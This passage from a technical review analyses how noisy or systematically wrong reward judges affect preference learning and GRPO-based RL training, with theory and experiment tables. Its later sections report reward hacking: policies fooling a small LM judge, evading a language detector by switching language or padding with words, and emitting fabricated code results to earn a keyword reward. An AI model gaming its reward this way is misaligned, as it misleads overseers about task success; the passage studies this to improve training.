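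*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) avoids fitting a reward to individual pairs. Its method learns what the preferred clips have in common as a group and rewards new behaviour for resembling them. On control tasks with 20% of the labels wrong, it scored 31% higher on average than competing methods. The method relies on the flipped clips having no consistent pattern.

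That condition matters for filters too. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made flips depend on features of the robot's behaviour, the similarity of the two clips or the gap in reward between them. They also tested a language model as the judge, and found that its errors resembled feature-dependent noise. In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method performed much worse, and a method with no explicit noise removal did better in the majority of settings. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that a filter treats surprising records as errors. A learner can't predict random flips, but it can learn to predict flips that follow a feature. The correct records then become the surprising ones, and the filter removes the evidence that could have corrected the reward.

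### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

A second kind of evidence can expose errors that filtering cannot. According to *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Ibarz and colleagues (2018) were the first to combine expert demonstrations with preferences between clips, in work on Atari games. The combination typically performed substantially better than either source alone. Later robotics work combined the two by Bayesian inference, but assumed the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features.

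The usual procedure for language models also uses both sources, but one after the other. The model first imitates demonstrations, then a reward model learns from preferences alone, and the policy trains on that reward. Li and colleagues point out that the demonstrations have no influence on the reward model, so they can't help it correct for noisy preferences. Their example is a question with two equally good answers, which demonstrators give equally often. A mistaken preference for one answer gives it a higher learned reward, so the final policy favours it.

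Suppose ten raters compare these two answers and seven happen to choose the first. Bradley–Terry gives a gap of log(7/3), or 0.85. With a beta of 0.5, a policy that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the first 84% of the time.

The method of Li and colleagues instead fits one reward function to both sources. It maximises

alpha × (fit of the resulting policy to the demonstrations) + (fit of the reward to the preferences),

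where the resulting policy is the best one for that reward under a KL penalty, and alpha sets the weight of the demonstrations. Setting alpha to zero gives the usual separate stages. If 40 demonstrations split evenly between the two answers, and each counts as much as one comparison, the joint fit reduces the gap to about 0.05. The policy then gives the first answer about 52% of the time. Li and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed standard training on language and robot-control tasks, especially when good preference data were scarce.

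Preferences can correct demonstrations in turn, partly because comparisons can cover behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. Li and colleagues note that demonstrations alone are a poor guide to the exact boundary between permissible and impermissible actions, which matters for safety. Suppose a demonstrator takes the right one of two steps 40% of the time, while raters comparing the two choose it 90% of the time. With equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, equal weights, a beta of 1 and an even starting policy, the joint fit takes the right step 65% of the time. This is better than the demonstrator's rate but worse than the 90% that the comparisons alone would give.

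The joint fit averages the demonstrations and preferences because nothing in it identifies which source is wrong. Alpha sets their relative weight, and a value that lets demonstrations correct bad preferences in one place will let bad demonstrations override good preferences in another. The joint fit also cannot correct a mistake that both sources share, such as when the demonstrator and the rater both believe that longer answers are better.

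Later methods use more varied data. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a few successful demonstrations with many comparisons of possibly poor behaviour. This mixture is realistic because comparisons are easier to collect. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) treats all feedback as partial rankings. Its method, LEOPARD, can learn from demonstrations of different quality, including examples of what not to do, so it doesn't have to assume that every demonstrated action is right. With limited feedback, LEOPARD outperformed earlier methods by a significant margin, and combining several types of feedback was often better than relying on one.

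## Theory: how judge accuracy sets the speed and endpoint of training

If errors are purely random and Youden's J is positive, good answers earn more observed reward than bad ones. This determines which policy is best, but not how fast training approaches it or whether training reaches it. Two papers on GRPO reach different conclusions about the endpoint, but they can both be right because they make different assumptions about the KL penalty. Rad and colleagues assume no penalty and conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of training, so a less accurate judge slows learning but the policy still ends up always right. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume a penalty and prove that noise makes the final success rate strictly lower.

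### How fast bad answers disappear

Rad and colleagues model one question at a time. They group the possible answers into recurring lines of reasoning, each either good or bad. The simplest version has one good answer and one bad one, and the policy gives the bad one with probability x.

The average observed rewards of good and bad answers differ by J, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation. The average advantage of a good answer therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

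J / sd,

where sd is the standard deviation of the observed reward. The average observed reward is q = 1 - b - J × x, and sd is √(q(1 - q)). With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and x = 0.5, q is 0.45 and sd is about 0.50, so the gap is 1.4. A perfect judge would give a gap of 2.

Two more steps turn this gap into a speed. The policy stores its preference for the bad answer as a score z, with x = 1 / (1 + exp(-z)). Averaged over the answers it samples, a policy-gradient step changes z by -eta × x(1 - x) × J / sd, where eta is the learning rate. The factor x(1 - x) appears because a step needs both kinds of answer to compare. A small change in z then changes x by x(1 - x) times as much, so the same factor appears twice:

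dx/dt = -eta × (J / sd) × x²(1 - x)²,

where t counts training steps. Learning is slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and fastest in between. If the judge is perfect or has equal error rates, the fastest point is x = 1/2, where x falls by eta × J / 8 per step.

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, x falls towards 0 and the policy ends up always right.
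- If J is 0, x stays where it is on average.
- If J is below 0, x rises towards 1 and the policy ends up always wrong.

These predictions average over infinitely many samples. Real training uses small groups, so x fluctuates around the predicted path, and the size of the fluctuations varies inversely with the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. At J = 0 only these fluctuations move the policy, so it can wander in either direction.

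### Why false negatives slow the end of training

Near the end of successful training, almost all answers are good. If the judge sometimes rejects good answers, sd levels off at √(b(1 - b)), and the equation becomes approximately dx/dt = -eta × (J / sd) × x². Its solution is

x ≈ √(b(1 - b)) / (eta × J × t).

If b = 0, the only rejections left are of bad answers. They become rarer as x falls, so sd shrinks towards √(J × x). Dividing by this small number magnifies the remaining signal, and the solution becomes

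x ≈ 4 / (eta² × J × t²).

Reaching a 0.1% share of bad answers therefore takes about 10 times as many steps as reaching 1% if the judge makes false negatives, but only about 3.2 times as many if it doesn't. The faster rate is still possible when the judge makes false positives.

As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues suggest that training with a judge of J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as long as training with a perfect one. This rule would be exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because noise then multiplies every average update by J. In ordinary GRPO, the slowdown also depends on the type of error and the stage of training. The table gives the training time predicted by the equation, as a multiple of the time with a perfect judge. Training starts with 80% bad answers, and all three judges have J = 0.4, so the rule of thumb would give 2.5 for all three.

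| Judge | Until 50% are bad | Until 10% are bad | Until 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false positives (a = 0.6, b = 0) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Equal error rates (a = b = 0.3) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Only false negatives (a = 0, b = 0.6) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

False negatives do less harm than false positives while most answers are bad, and more harm once most are good. In Rad and colleagues' training runs, which began with a model that was usually wrong, a judge with only false negatives gave slightly better results than one with only false positives and the same J. They interpret this as support for the late-time rates, but under those rates the judge with only false positives should do better. The result fits the theory's prediction for early training better.

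### Answers that are rare or missing at the start

If the policy never gives a good answer, x is 1 and the equation gives no change, however accurate the judge is, because there are no good answers to approve. Rad and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that RLVR mainly improves success on the first attempt, while the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts sometimes shrinks.

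Very rare good answers are learnable in theory, but slowly. False positives slow this early stage in the same way that false negatives slow the end of training. With a perfect judge, making the good answer 10 times rarer at the start makes the wait to learn it about 3.2 times longer. If the judge has false positives, and the good answer is so rare that they outnumber correct approvals, the wait becomes about 10 times longer. The wait is also less predictable in practice, because a good answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight samples.

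When a problem has several good answers, the same process favors the more common ones, because they are sampled more often and so receive larger updates. If a policy solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by another 40% of the time, training with a positive J eventually leaves only the first method, even though the judge rates both equally. This also happens with a perfect judge, and noise changes only how fast it happens.

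Bad answers become more evenly spread as they decline. This slows their removal, because the speed is proportional to the sum of each answer's squared share of its own group, good or bad. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for one good answer and one bad answer, but 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for one good answer and ten equally common bad ones. If J is negative, the good answers spread out as they decline, and the policy converges on a single bad answer.

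### The KL penalty and the final success rate

The KL penalty adds a pull back towards the starting policy. Let the gain be the increase in log((1 - x) / x), the log-odds of a good answer, since the start of training. Applying the same gradient step to the reward and the penalty gives

dx/dt = -eta × x²(1 - x)² × (J / sd - beta × gain).

The pull grows with the gain, and training stops when

gain = J / (beta × sd).

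If beta is 0 and J is positive, the reward always drives x towards 0. With a penalty, x can settle above 0, and J affects where it settles.

El Mansouri and colleagues reach the same stopping point by a different route. They build on Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, who analysed GRPO with a perfect judge and a KL penalty. In this model, training proceeds in rounds. Each round calculates advantages from the previous policy, then finds the exact policy that maximises expected advantage minus the penalty. Mroueh proved that the success rate converges to a level above the starting one. With noise, the odds of success after each round are

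starting odds × exp(J / (beta × sd)),

where sd comes from the previous round's policy.

The proof that noise lowers the endpoint depends on how errors change sd. If s is the success rate, the variance of the observed reward is

sd² = J² × s(1 - s) + s × b(1 - b) + (1 - s) × a(1 - a).

With a perfect judge, J is 1 and only the first term of the variance remains, so J / sd is 1 / √(s(1 - s)). Errors multiply that term by J², which alone would leave J / sd unchanged because sd would shrink in proportion to J. But errors also add the other two terms, which make sd larger and J / sd smaller. Each round therefore raises the odds by less than with a perfect judge, and the process settles at a lower success rate. As long as J is positive, though, the exponent is positive and the policy still does better than at the start.

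The size of the loss depends on beta. It is easiest to see without GRPO's division by sd, when the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds by exp(J / beta). Starting from 20% success, the final success rates are:

| Beta | J = 1 | J = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 93% |
| 0.04 | practically 100% | 99.98% |

At a beta of 0.5, the less accurate judge lowers the endpoint by 29 percentage points, and longer training doesn't make up the difference. At 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the reduction is negligible. A small penalty therefore gives almost the same endpoint as no penalty.

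GRPO's division by sd, which is at most 0.5, strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. With the same 20% start and a beta of 0.5, the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues gives a final success rate of almost 100% for a perfect judge and 55% for one with a = b = 0.3. But their experiments used a beta of only 0.01. With that beta and the same start, the formula gives a final failure rate of about one in 100 million even for their least accurate simulated judge, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. The formula therefore can't explain the many percentage points of accuracy lost to noise in their training runs. Limited training is a more likely cause.

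Rad and colleagues also extend their main result to include the penalty, and find a single stable endpoint. It is better than the starting policy if J is positive, the same if J is 0 and worse if J is negative. As beta approaches 0, the endpoint approaches the always-right policy if J is positive and the always-wrong policy if J is negative. Their endpoint also depends on the learning rate, because they apply a different kind of gradient step to the penalty than to the reward. In the version without division by sd, a misleading judge with J = -0.2 would lower success from 20% to 14% at a beta of 0.5, rather than to zero as it would without the penalty.

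### What the result depends on

The conclusion that noise affects only the speed of training depends on there being no KL penalty, the judge's errors depending only on whether the answer is good, error rates staying fixed, and training continuing indefinitely.

The earlier example with the convincing wrong answer C breaks the first assumption. J is positive at the start, so the equation predicts steady progress towards 100% success, but success rises only at first. The good answer A is much more common than C, so it receives larger updates and displaces the plainly bad answer B. But the judge approves C more often than A, so C eventually displaces A too. This takes much longer because C is so rare, and a run that stops early would look like a success. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly warns that growth at one point in training does not guarantee continued growth. It also proves that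 no method that observes only the training record can give a guarantee that holds for every assignment of right and wrong to the answers it considers.

Error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one reference-free verifier rejected 68% of a weak model's bad answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At the higher rate, J is positive only if b is below 0.17. Rad and colleagues note that their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment if J varies. Suppose J falls as the policy improves and reaches zero at 70% success. Training then raises success when it is below 70% and lowers it when it is above, so the policy settles at 70%, and noise has changed the endpoint even though J started positive and there was no penalty.

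J can also differ between questions. The same verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. If a were 0.83 on both, J would be -0.32 on the hardest problems and 0.16 on the easiest. The policy would get worse on the hardest problems while improving on the easiest, and an average J could hide this. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows error rates to vary by question but requires J to be positive on every one.

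The equation also treats each question as if it had its own policy. In a real language model, an update for one question changes the answers to others, which can spread improvements and mistakes. Rad and colleagues show that clipping, which limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, has little effect if the steps are small enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cautions that finite steps, clipping and the widely used Adam optimiser can each change the training dynamics.

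A policy that would become perfect after unlimited training can be far from perfect when a real run ends. In the table of training times, reducing bad answers to 1% takes 5.9 times as long with a judge that has a = b = 0.3 as with a perfect one. After the number of steps needed with a perfect judge, the policy trained with the noisy judge would still give about 10% bad answers. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes this kind of gap by training two small models on school mathematics with planted errors. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more sampled answers per question. This is evidence against the practical advice to compensate for noise with computation, but it doesn't directly test the equation, in which extra samples reduce random fluctuations without adding training steps.

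*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring errors by training three families of models with program tests that were too lenient but had a positive J. As the theory predicts, wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common in any family. Their share tended to fall in one family but stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued for twice as long. A very slow decline would look much the same over that period, so the result doesn't show whether these errors would eventually disappear.

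## Experiments that flip rewards at random

In theory, random errors slow learning but don't reverse it, as long as J is positive. To test this, researchers take a checker they trust, such as a set of program tests, and randomly flip its verdicts at a chosen rate during training. They then score the trained model with the unaltered checker. Controlling the error rate lets them compare runs that differ only in noise. In these experiments, "correct" means approved by the trusted checker, so a program that passes its tests counts as correct even if it would fail on other inputs.

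### Flipping whole groups of verdicts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained language models to write short Python programs, using 374 problems from the public collection MBPP for training and another 90 for evaluation. Each problem has three tests, and a program's reward is the share it passes, so each yes-or-no verdict is the result of one test. An answer with no code block scored -0.25, a penalty that was never flipped. Training used GRPO with 16 programs per problem and no KL penalty.

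They flipped passes and failures with equal probability, in four different ways:

- each test result separately
- all three results for one program
- one test's results for all 16 programs
- every result for all 16 programs

Each time a problem came up again, they drew the flips afresh.

The main experiment flipped every result for all 16 programs. It trained Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training, three to six times at each flip rate. Each score below is the average of two evaluations late in training, after steps 239 and 259.

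| Flip rate | Score | Difference from clean rewards, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 0.882 | -0.8 | -4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.884 | -0.6 | -3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 0.885 | -0.5 | -2.7 to +1.7 |
| 20% | 0.884 | -0.6 | -2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 0.876 | -1.4 | -3.5 to +0.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | -2.0 | -4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | -8.4 | -13.1 to -3.8 |
| 50% | 0.355 | -53.5 | -107.3 to +0.3 |

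The average loss stays below 1 point up to a flip rate of 20%, but it is large and clear at 40%. For rates up to 20%, the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points, and they reflect only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems. A different set of problems would add more variation. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim that any particular flip rate is safe.

Even at 40%, the model hadn't lost the ability to solve the problems. On a stricter measure that requires a program to pass all three tests, its first attempt succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% after clean training. Given 16 attempts, both models solved 89.4% of the problems. (These are the best scores from two runs each.)

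At a flip rate of 50%, J is 0 and the test results are useless. The best scores in these runs still averaged 0.599, up from a starting score of 0.487, but the average late in training was only 0.355. The model probably improved because the penalty for answers without code was never flipped. A program earned 0.5 on average whatever its quality, while an answer without code earned -0.25, so the model could still learn to produce code. Early in training, answers often ran out of space before they were finished, so some of the improvement at every flip rate may come from learning to finish an answer rather than from better programming.

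Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions, with one run per setting and a variant of GRPO. The best scores were 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% group flips and 0.603 with 30%, compared with 0.540 before training. Training with clean rewards raised the score by only 6 points, so this is a weak test of how much noise reduces the benefit of training.

Flipping smaller units did more damage. The next table compares the four ways of flipping at a rate of 10%, using the best score in each run. The number of runs is in brackets.

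| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| Every result for all 16 programs | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| All results for one program | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test result for one program | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |

Flips within a group lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 points for flips that affect the whole group. The pattern holds for both models, but the size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few runs.

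### Why whole-group flips do less damage

GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group, so flipping the entire group reverses the update without scrambling it. Suppose answer i has reward r_i, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation sd. The flip turns r_i into 1 - r_i and m into 1 - m, and leaves sd unchanged. The new advantage is

((1 - r_i) - (1 - m)) / sd = -(r_i - m) / sd = -A_i.

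If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

(1 - f) × A_i + f × (-A_i) = (1 - 2f) × A_i.

When 20% of rewards are flipped, the average update has the same direction as it would without flips, but only 60% of the strength. Each training step in this experiment used 48 problems, so about 10 pushed the model in the wrong direction and 38 in the right one.

Flipping each program's results separately gives the same average rewards as flipping the whole group's together, but two equally good programs can receive different rewards. If all 16 programs pass every test, a whole-group flip still gives them all the same reward, but separate 10% flips give them differing rewards 81% of the time. When that happens, training makes a random subset of the correct programs less likely.

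Separate flips also weaken the useful part of the signal, because they increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With binary rewards, a large group and 90% of answers right, separate flips at 10% leave 62% of the clean gap between right and wrong answers, while group flips leave 80%. Plesner and colleagues caution that this algebra doesn't prove which kind of flip gives better results on new problems.

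The factor 1 - 2f is exact only for the average update before clipping, and only if no answer in the group receives the format penalty. In these experiments, clipping removed the incentive to lower the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than 20% or raise it by more than 28% relative to the policy that generated the answers. When probabilities have already moved outside these limits, flipped rewards add a pull back towards the limits, even at a flip rate of 50%. The Adam optimiser then rescales the updates again.

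Whole-group flips also can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Plesner and colleagues tested 25 combinations of the two error rates. For each group, they randomly decided whether to fail all passing results and, separately, whether to pass all failing ones. If both happen, the update is reversed, and if only one happens, every reward in the group is the same and the update vanishes. When one rate is 0.3 and the other is 0.1, the update survives 63% of the time, reverses 3% of the time and vanishes 34% of the time, regardless of which rate is which.

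### Flipping each answer separately

Rad and colleagues flipped the verdict on each answer independently, so their experiment can separate the two kinds of error. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two passes (1,410 steps), using GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives the average first-attempt success rate on 594 other problems, over five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of these problems.

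| J | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | Success rate | Change from start, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| -0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | -12.6 |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The gains are roughly proportional to J, as they would be if noise mainly slowed training and every run stopped early. All the runs with positive J were still improving when they ended, so they can't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

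At J = 0.3, false positives lowered the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives did, which fits the theory's prediction for a model that is still usually wrong.

At J = -0.1, the model lost nearly all its ability, a much larger decline than the equation implies. At the starting success rate, the implied decline is less than a third as fast as the improvement in either run at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that worse models may write longer answers, which get a reward of 0 if they exceed the length limit. This would add false negatives that aren't random and push J down further.

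El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped each answer's verdict separately, but found losses from almost nothing to 30.7 points. Their main runs used Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with five answers per question. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and three others on the harder MATH collection. The table gives the loss in final accuracy, in points, compared with clean rewards. These runs did not correct for the noise.

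| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | | 9.2 | | 14.7 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | | 1.8 | | 0.2 | |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | | 12.8 | | 27.4 | |

In every setting, b was 0.1 higher than a. For most models, the loss in accuracy grows steadily as J falls. Llama-3.2-3B is the exception and did slightly better with the less accurate judge, but each entry comes from a single run, so that difference could easily be chance. The table compares only final accuracies, so a small loss could mean that a model tolerates noise well or that it had little to gain from training.

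### Flipping question by question

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards for a chosen share of questions. The experiment used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing answers within a group. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as expected at J = 0.

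Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of questions were flipped. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

### Why the losses differ

The experiments disagree even at similar values of J:

| Experiment | What each flip reverses | J | Loss compared with clean rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | All answers in a group | 0.4 | 2.0 |
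| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | All answers to a question | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | All answers to a question | 0.4 | Collapse |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | One answer | 0.3 | 4.8 to 6.2 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, three models on MATH | One answer | 0.3 | 0.2 to 27.4 |

The scores come from different tests, so the losses aren't directly comparable. The two Qwen models with group or question flips improved about 95% as much as with clean training, while the model trained by Rad and colleagues improved 40% as much with false negatives and 23% as much with false positives.

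The unit of flipping explains part of this, since Plesner and colleagues found larger losses from single-answer flips with everything else held fixed. But those losses were under 5 points at a flip rate of 10%, so the unit can't explain all of it.

Training length probably matters too. Plesner and colleagues' model trained on only 374 problems, so by step 259 it had seen each one about 33 times, and each time the reward was flipped or not at random. At a flip rate of 20%, the chance that a given problem's reward is flipped on most of those visits is about 1 in 18,000. The chance rises to 0.8% at a flip rate of 30% and 12% at 40%, which is roughly where performance drops. These figures are only a rough guide, because the model changes between visits and what it learns from one problem affects others. Rad and colleagues' model saw each problem just twice, so it had far less opportunity to average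 out the errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues made ten passes through their data, which is more than Rad and colleagues did, but they turned clipping off. In a separate 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, they compared training with and without it:

| J | No clipping | Clipping at -20% and +28% | Clipping at -20% and +20% | Clipping at -10% and +15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.3% | 57.4% | 57.0% | 50.3% |
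| 0.5 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 43.6% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 34.4% |

Ordinary clipping added about 6 points, but very tight clipping made the results worse. The test didn't include clean rewards, so clipping may help training in general rather than protect against noise. Even with ordinary clipping, accuracy fell by 8 to 10 points as J went from 0.7 to 0.3.

El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, unlike the other two GRPO experiments. With a beta of 0.01, the penalty is too weak to account for losses of this size, although Gupta and Joshi cite it as another explanation.

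Model family also matters, but its effect differs between studies. In Lv and colleagues' results, Qwen appears robust and Llama fragile, whereas in El Mansouri and colleagues' MATH runs, a Llama model lost least and a Qwen model lost most. Some models are also unstable without added noise. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with clean rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505. With 10% group flips, a single run peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. A collapse under noise may therefore partly reflect a training setup that was already unstable.

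A model's earlier training can also hide the effect of bad rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One suggestion is that clipping strengthens the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had seen the test before, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. An improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from noisy rewards.

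### Errors that don't average out

In most of these experiments, errors are independent across visits to the same problem. But many real errors are systematic, and a wrong answer key would be wrong on all 33 visits. The policy also can't exploit random flips. Training that tolerates 20% random flips therefore may not tolerate a judge that is wrong 20% of the time.

Plesner and colleagues tried a less artificial source of error by replacing the program tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B separately with a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 30-billion-parameter judge, and scored both trained models with the real tests.

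| Judge | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, the score peaked after only 39 steps and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. The final score was well below the 0.81 that remained after 40% of groups were flipped at random. This is consistent with the policy learning to produce programs that fooled the judge, but the experiment didn't identify how they did so.

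Both judges approved more than 90% of the results that deserved approval, so false negatives were uncommon. The smaller judge's approvals were less often correct, which suggests that false positives caused the problem. However, the share of correct approvals also falls when the policy writes worse programs, and each judge evaluated only programs from the policy it was training. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising practitioners to put the correctness of approvals first, but its current version says that these runs can't support that as a general preference. Settling the question would require testing both judges on the same programs and changing one type of error at a time.

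## Experiments with errors that recur

Systematic errors, unlike random flips, can train a policy to produce or avoid whatever feature triggers them. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker, which let them track the true reward throughout training. The task was adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can generate unlimited questions, each of the 500 training steps used 64 new ones, with four answers to each. The two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, initially got roughly 20% of answers right. Training used a close variant of GRPO.

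The planted errors were of four kinds:

- Format: the checker rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula or, in a second version, right answers that don't.
- Language: it rejects right answers written in English.
- Near miss: it approves wrong answers that are off by less than 10% or, in a second version, less than 100%.
- Keyword: it approves any answer that contains a certain word, such as "Certainly" or "python".

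The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new questions correctly on the first attempt, with random errors for comparison.

| Judge used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false negatives, b = 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Random false positives, a = 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
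| Rejects answers without displayed formulas | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approves answers off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves answers off by less than 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Approves "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The model first dropped the rejected feature and then improved as usual. It improved even with the judge that rejected English, which at first turned down almost every right answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which fooled the program that detected the language. With two of the false-negative judges, however, OLMo was still 9 to 14 points behind clean training after 500 steps, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have caught up. The model can recover only if it has some way to avoid the rejected feature. If a judge rejects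 every answer to one type of question, the model can't learn anything from those questions.

Systematic false positives did more lasting damage. With the near-miss judges, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. The judges then approved almost every answer, so learning plateaued.

The two keywords had very different effects because the models learned a style of answer along with each word. Answers that began with "Certainly!" then did the sum in the usual way, mostly correctly. Answers with "python" contained code followed by a made-up result, since nothing ran the code. Egashira and colleagues found that a judge can cause this kind of collapse even if it approves very few wrong answers at the start. Because the keyword judges also never reject a right answer, J can be close to 1 when such a run begins. A judge that approves a random 50% of wrong answers has a J of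 only 0.5, yet Qwen trained with it scored 82.2%.

The same three outcomes appeared with three different random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Predicting a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between keywords by their conditional advantage. To calculate it for a feature, they score every answer with the true reward from the perfect checker, compute each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the feature. Suppose 20% of all answers are right and all questions are equally hard, so the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.4. If 30% of the answers with some feature are right, its conditional advantage is (0.3 - 0.2) / 0.4 = +0.25. If only 14% are right, it is -0.15.

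They tested this idea on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they trained the model with a judge that approved every answer containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition, with correct working |
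| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in otherwise ordinary working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | -0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the instructions instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | -0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare at the start. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start, but tended to die out if they were rare.

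Starting frequency may matter because the phrase's advantage shrinks as the model learns to answer correctly. At first, an ordinary answer earns about 0.2 on average and an answer with the phrase earns 1, an advantage of 0.8. Once 90% of ordinary answers are right, the advantage is only 0.1. A common phrase can take over while the advantage is large, but a rare one appears in too few groups to do so. An answer with a rare phrase would still earn slightly more than an ordinary answer at the end, like the convincing wrong answer C in the earlier example, so these runs of at most 300 steps can't rule out a later takeover.

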